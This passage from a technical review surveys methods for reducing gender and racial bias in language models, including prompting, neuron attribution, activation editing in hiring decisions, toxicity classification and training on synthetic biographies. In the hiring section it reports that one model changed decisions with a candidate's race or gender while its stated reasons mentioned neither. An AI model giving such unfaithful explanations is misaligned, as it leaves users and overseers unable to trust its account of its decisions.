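| Auto-Debias | 72.3% | 28.4 | 71.8% | 27.3 |
| IG² | 71.4% | 27.8 | 72.0% | 25.1 |
| Forward attribution | 73.4% | 26.4 | 77.3% | 14.9 |
| Backward attribution | 71.2% | 6.5 | 75.0% | 10.5 |

No prompt worked on both models. Self-debiasing narrowed the gap by 2.6 points in Llama 3.1 but widened it by 4.6 in Llama 3.2. The other two prompts widened it in both. Auto-Debias and IG² had almost no effect on Llama 3.1.

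Results on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups, suggest why prompting works poorly here. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the right response is "unknown". Self-debiasing raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on these questions from 54.5% to 87.7%, but lowered it from 91.2% to 73.0% on questions that the text does answer. The prompt apparently made the model more cautious generally, which doesn't help on BIOS, where every biography has an occupation and "unknown" is not an option. Asking for step-by-step reasoning has a similar limit. Sivakumar and colleagues found that it made the coreference answers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fairer on average but left the pattern of occupational bias almost intact.

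Backward attribution cut the gap by 77% in one model and 59% in the other, with little or no loss of accuracy. It probably suits BIOS better than forward attribution because it targets neurons that make the output depend on a stated gender, and many biographies state the person's gender. The large effect also fits the earlier results for frozen models, since a prompted model is a frozen model whose last layer is not retrained. In frozen BERT, LEACE more than halved the gap until the researchers refitted the last layer.

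Still, the result needs to be replicated. The method fixes between 10% and 40% of the neurons, so it is not narrowly targeted, and the results depend heavily on the constant. On the gender questions of StereoSet, Llama 3.1 preferred the stereotyped answer 77% of the time. Fixing 10% of the neurons at 2 with forward attribution lowered this to 69%, but fixing 30% of them at 1 raised it to 79%. Lin and colleagues chose the settings by searching over such combinations.

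They also compared their method with fixing randomly chosen neurons, but only on StereoSet and WinoBias, a coreference test. On WinoBias, backward attribution reduced Llama 3.1's preference for stereotyped pronouns from 25 points to 1, while fixing random neurons reduced it only to 20. The same control on BIOS would show how much of the improvement there depends on choosing the right neurons.

### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

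*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested a method closer to mean projection. The models answered yes or no to whether a candidate for an IT job should get an interview. Versions of the same real résumé differed only in the name and other signals of race and gender, so any difference in interview rates between the versions counts as bias.

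All the prompts contained one of four warnings against discrimination. The warnings seemed to work when the prompts gave only a bare job description, and the four open models tested (from the Gemma and Mistral families, with 12 to 27 billion parameters) had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the researchers added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

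Clear biases always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text did not change that. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but mentioned neither in its stated reasons.

To remove the bias from the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the vectors at every layer and every token while the model processed a résumé. They first ran each model on short synthetic descriptions of people and calculated the mean vector for each group. For race and for gender, they took the difference between the two means, divided each number in it by that number's standard deviation, and scaled the result to a direction *u* of length one. The target *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. Each vector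 *v* then becomes

*v*′ = *v* − Σ (*u*·*v* − *b*) *u*

where the sum covers race and gender. The edit therefore moves every candidate to the neutral midpoint. Moving them to zero instead worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral in early trials but left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

The theorem in *LEACE* implies that this edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations turns *u* away from the difference in means, so part of that difference can survive. The edit still worked on real résumés, even though the directions came from synthetic text. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

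The edit also reduced bias from a proxy for race, university affiliation, even though it was derived from descriptions that state or signal race more directly. The researchers removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Removing the names did not prevent the models from favouring candidates from the historically Black institutions. An affiliation can also suggest prestige or region, so race may not explain the whole preference.

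This success is consistent with the weak results of erasure on BIOS, because the hiring test is easier in one respect. The two versions of a résumé differ only in the signals of race and gender, so a model that cannot use those signals must treat them alike. Biographies of real men and women differ in many other ways, and those differences remain when gender is hidden. The hiring test also has no correct answers, and equal interview rates don't show that a model picks the right people.

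The edit's side effects varied by model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 0.5 in Gemma 2, but by 3.7 in the smaller Gemma 3. Gemma 3's overall interview rate with the realistic prompt also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if half of the candidates trail the other half by 11 points, bringing them up to the same level raises the average by only about 5 points, so the edit seems to have made Gemma 3 more lenient towards everyone.

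### Toxicity

Kher and colleagues also analysed stored answers from 56 language models, most from 2022 and 2023, that had been asked whether comments were toxic. Of the 2,000 comments, all from CivilComments, half mentioned Black people and half mentioned white people. They measured the difference between the two halves in the share of comments that each model called toxic.

These models were barely usable as toxicity classifiers. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, labeling every comment harmless would give an accuracy of 70.6%, and only six models did better. Four others had exactly that accuracy and a gap of zero, evidently because they never labeled anything toxic. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 72.0% but a gap of 23.1 points. These results are weak evidence about current systems.

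More recent models do much better overall, though some still treat groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on templates from HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, and changed only the group that each sentence mentions. All four models agreed closely with the correct labels. But in 10.5% of the hateful templates, Hy4 caught the abuse against one group and missed it against another. The same happened in 6.2% of the hateful templates for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

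To reduce false alarms, *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes learning explicit exceptions to a moderation policy, each with limits on when it applies. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it could suit users who can change only the prompt. Unlike scrubbing, it keeps identity terms in the text.

### Bias across post-training stages

Developers use post-training to make models more polite and helpful, but it does not necessarily remove stereotypes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* followed OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through three stages of post-training: fine-tuning on instructions, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender. A second language model then labelled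 the character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories.

Post-training raised the odds of a female character to 2.31 times their original level after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the characters in an occupation were women at the start, their share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76%. Most of the change came with instruction tuning, and the uncertainty ranges of the three estimates overlap widely.

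The occupational stereotypes persisted. Across all stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. An occupation in which 1% of characters were women at the start would reach only about 3%. These figures come from a regression that assumes the same proportional change in the odds for every occupation, so they can't show whether the differences between occupations narrowed somewhat. In the raw shares, the most male-dominated occupations still had the lowest percentages of female characters.

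A model can therefore lean towards women on average and still associate carpentry with men. However, the experiment used stories and did not measure whether the later versions recognise more female carpenters from their biographies.

### Training on synthetic biographies

A team without labelled data may ask a language model to write some. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested how training on such text affects bias. They first trained all the weights of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 27,752 human-written BIOS biographies, with equal numbers for each occupation. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote about half the text. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies using three human examples as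 a guide.

After each round, the model classified human biographies that it had not trained on by choosing between the correct occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The researchers define their gap as the average squared TPR difference, without a square root, so only its changes between rounds are informative.

| Training | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU |
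|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Round 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| Round 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| Round 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| Round 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The gap grew in the first round of both versions, before general ability had dropped much. In the few-shot version, it later shrank almost to its original size, but by then the model's MMLU score was at about chance (25%) and its accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%. The narrowing seems to reflect the model's loss of ability more than a reduction in bias.

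Proskurina and colleagues also restarted training from an earlier model in every round, so that only the synthetic text changed. After five rounds, the gap still reached 17.9 in the seeded version and 18.9 in the few-shot version, so the text must be a source of some of the added bias. They conclude that restarting partly protects against this bias. That holds for the seeded version, but the few-shot gap ended higher with restarts than without.

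Perplexity, the usual measure of training progress, would not have revealed the problem. In the seeded version, it fell from 16.1 to 10.6, which normally indicates improvement, but the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text, and a model can easily predict its own writing. Anyone who trains a classifier on generated text needs to measure the gap on human text.

### Older methods on larger models

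Full fine-tuning of a model with billions of parameters is expensive, so many teams use LoRA instead. There is little evidence on how LoRA affects bias. In Arzaghi and colleagues' employment task, debiasing had a much smaller effect after LoRA training than in a frozen model. This suggests that LoRA is enough to make a model respond to debiasing more like a fully fine-tuned BERT than like a frozen model. There seems to be no similar comparison on BIOS or WIKI.

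Scrubbing has had one clear success in models this large, when Matton and colleagues removed gender references from biographies at classification time. No one seems to have tested scrubbing for toxicity classification at this scale, so it is unknown whether a large model fine-tuned on comments without identity terms would still flag "gay" as toxic, as BERT and RoBERTa did.

No one appears to have tested proxy masking during fine-tuning on large models. The experiment with university affiliations suggests that large models use proxies, but it doesn't show that masking those proxies in the training data would help.

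Erasure has the most evidence. Researchers have applied it to vectors from frozen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to Llama's choice of pronouns, and to hiring decisions in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They have not yet edited gender at every layer of a prompted model and measured the TPR gap on BIOS. Karvonen and Marks's procedure would need few changes for this experiment, since it requires only open weights and a set of texts labelled by gender.
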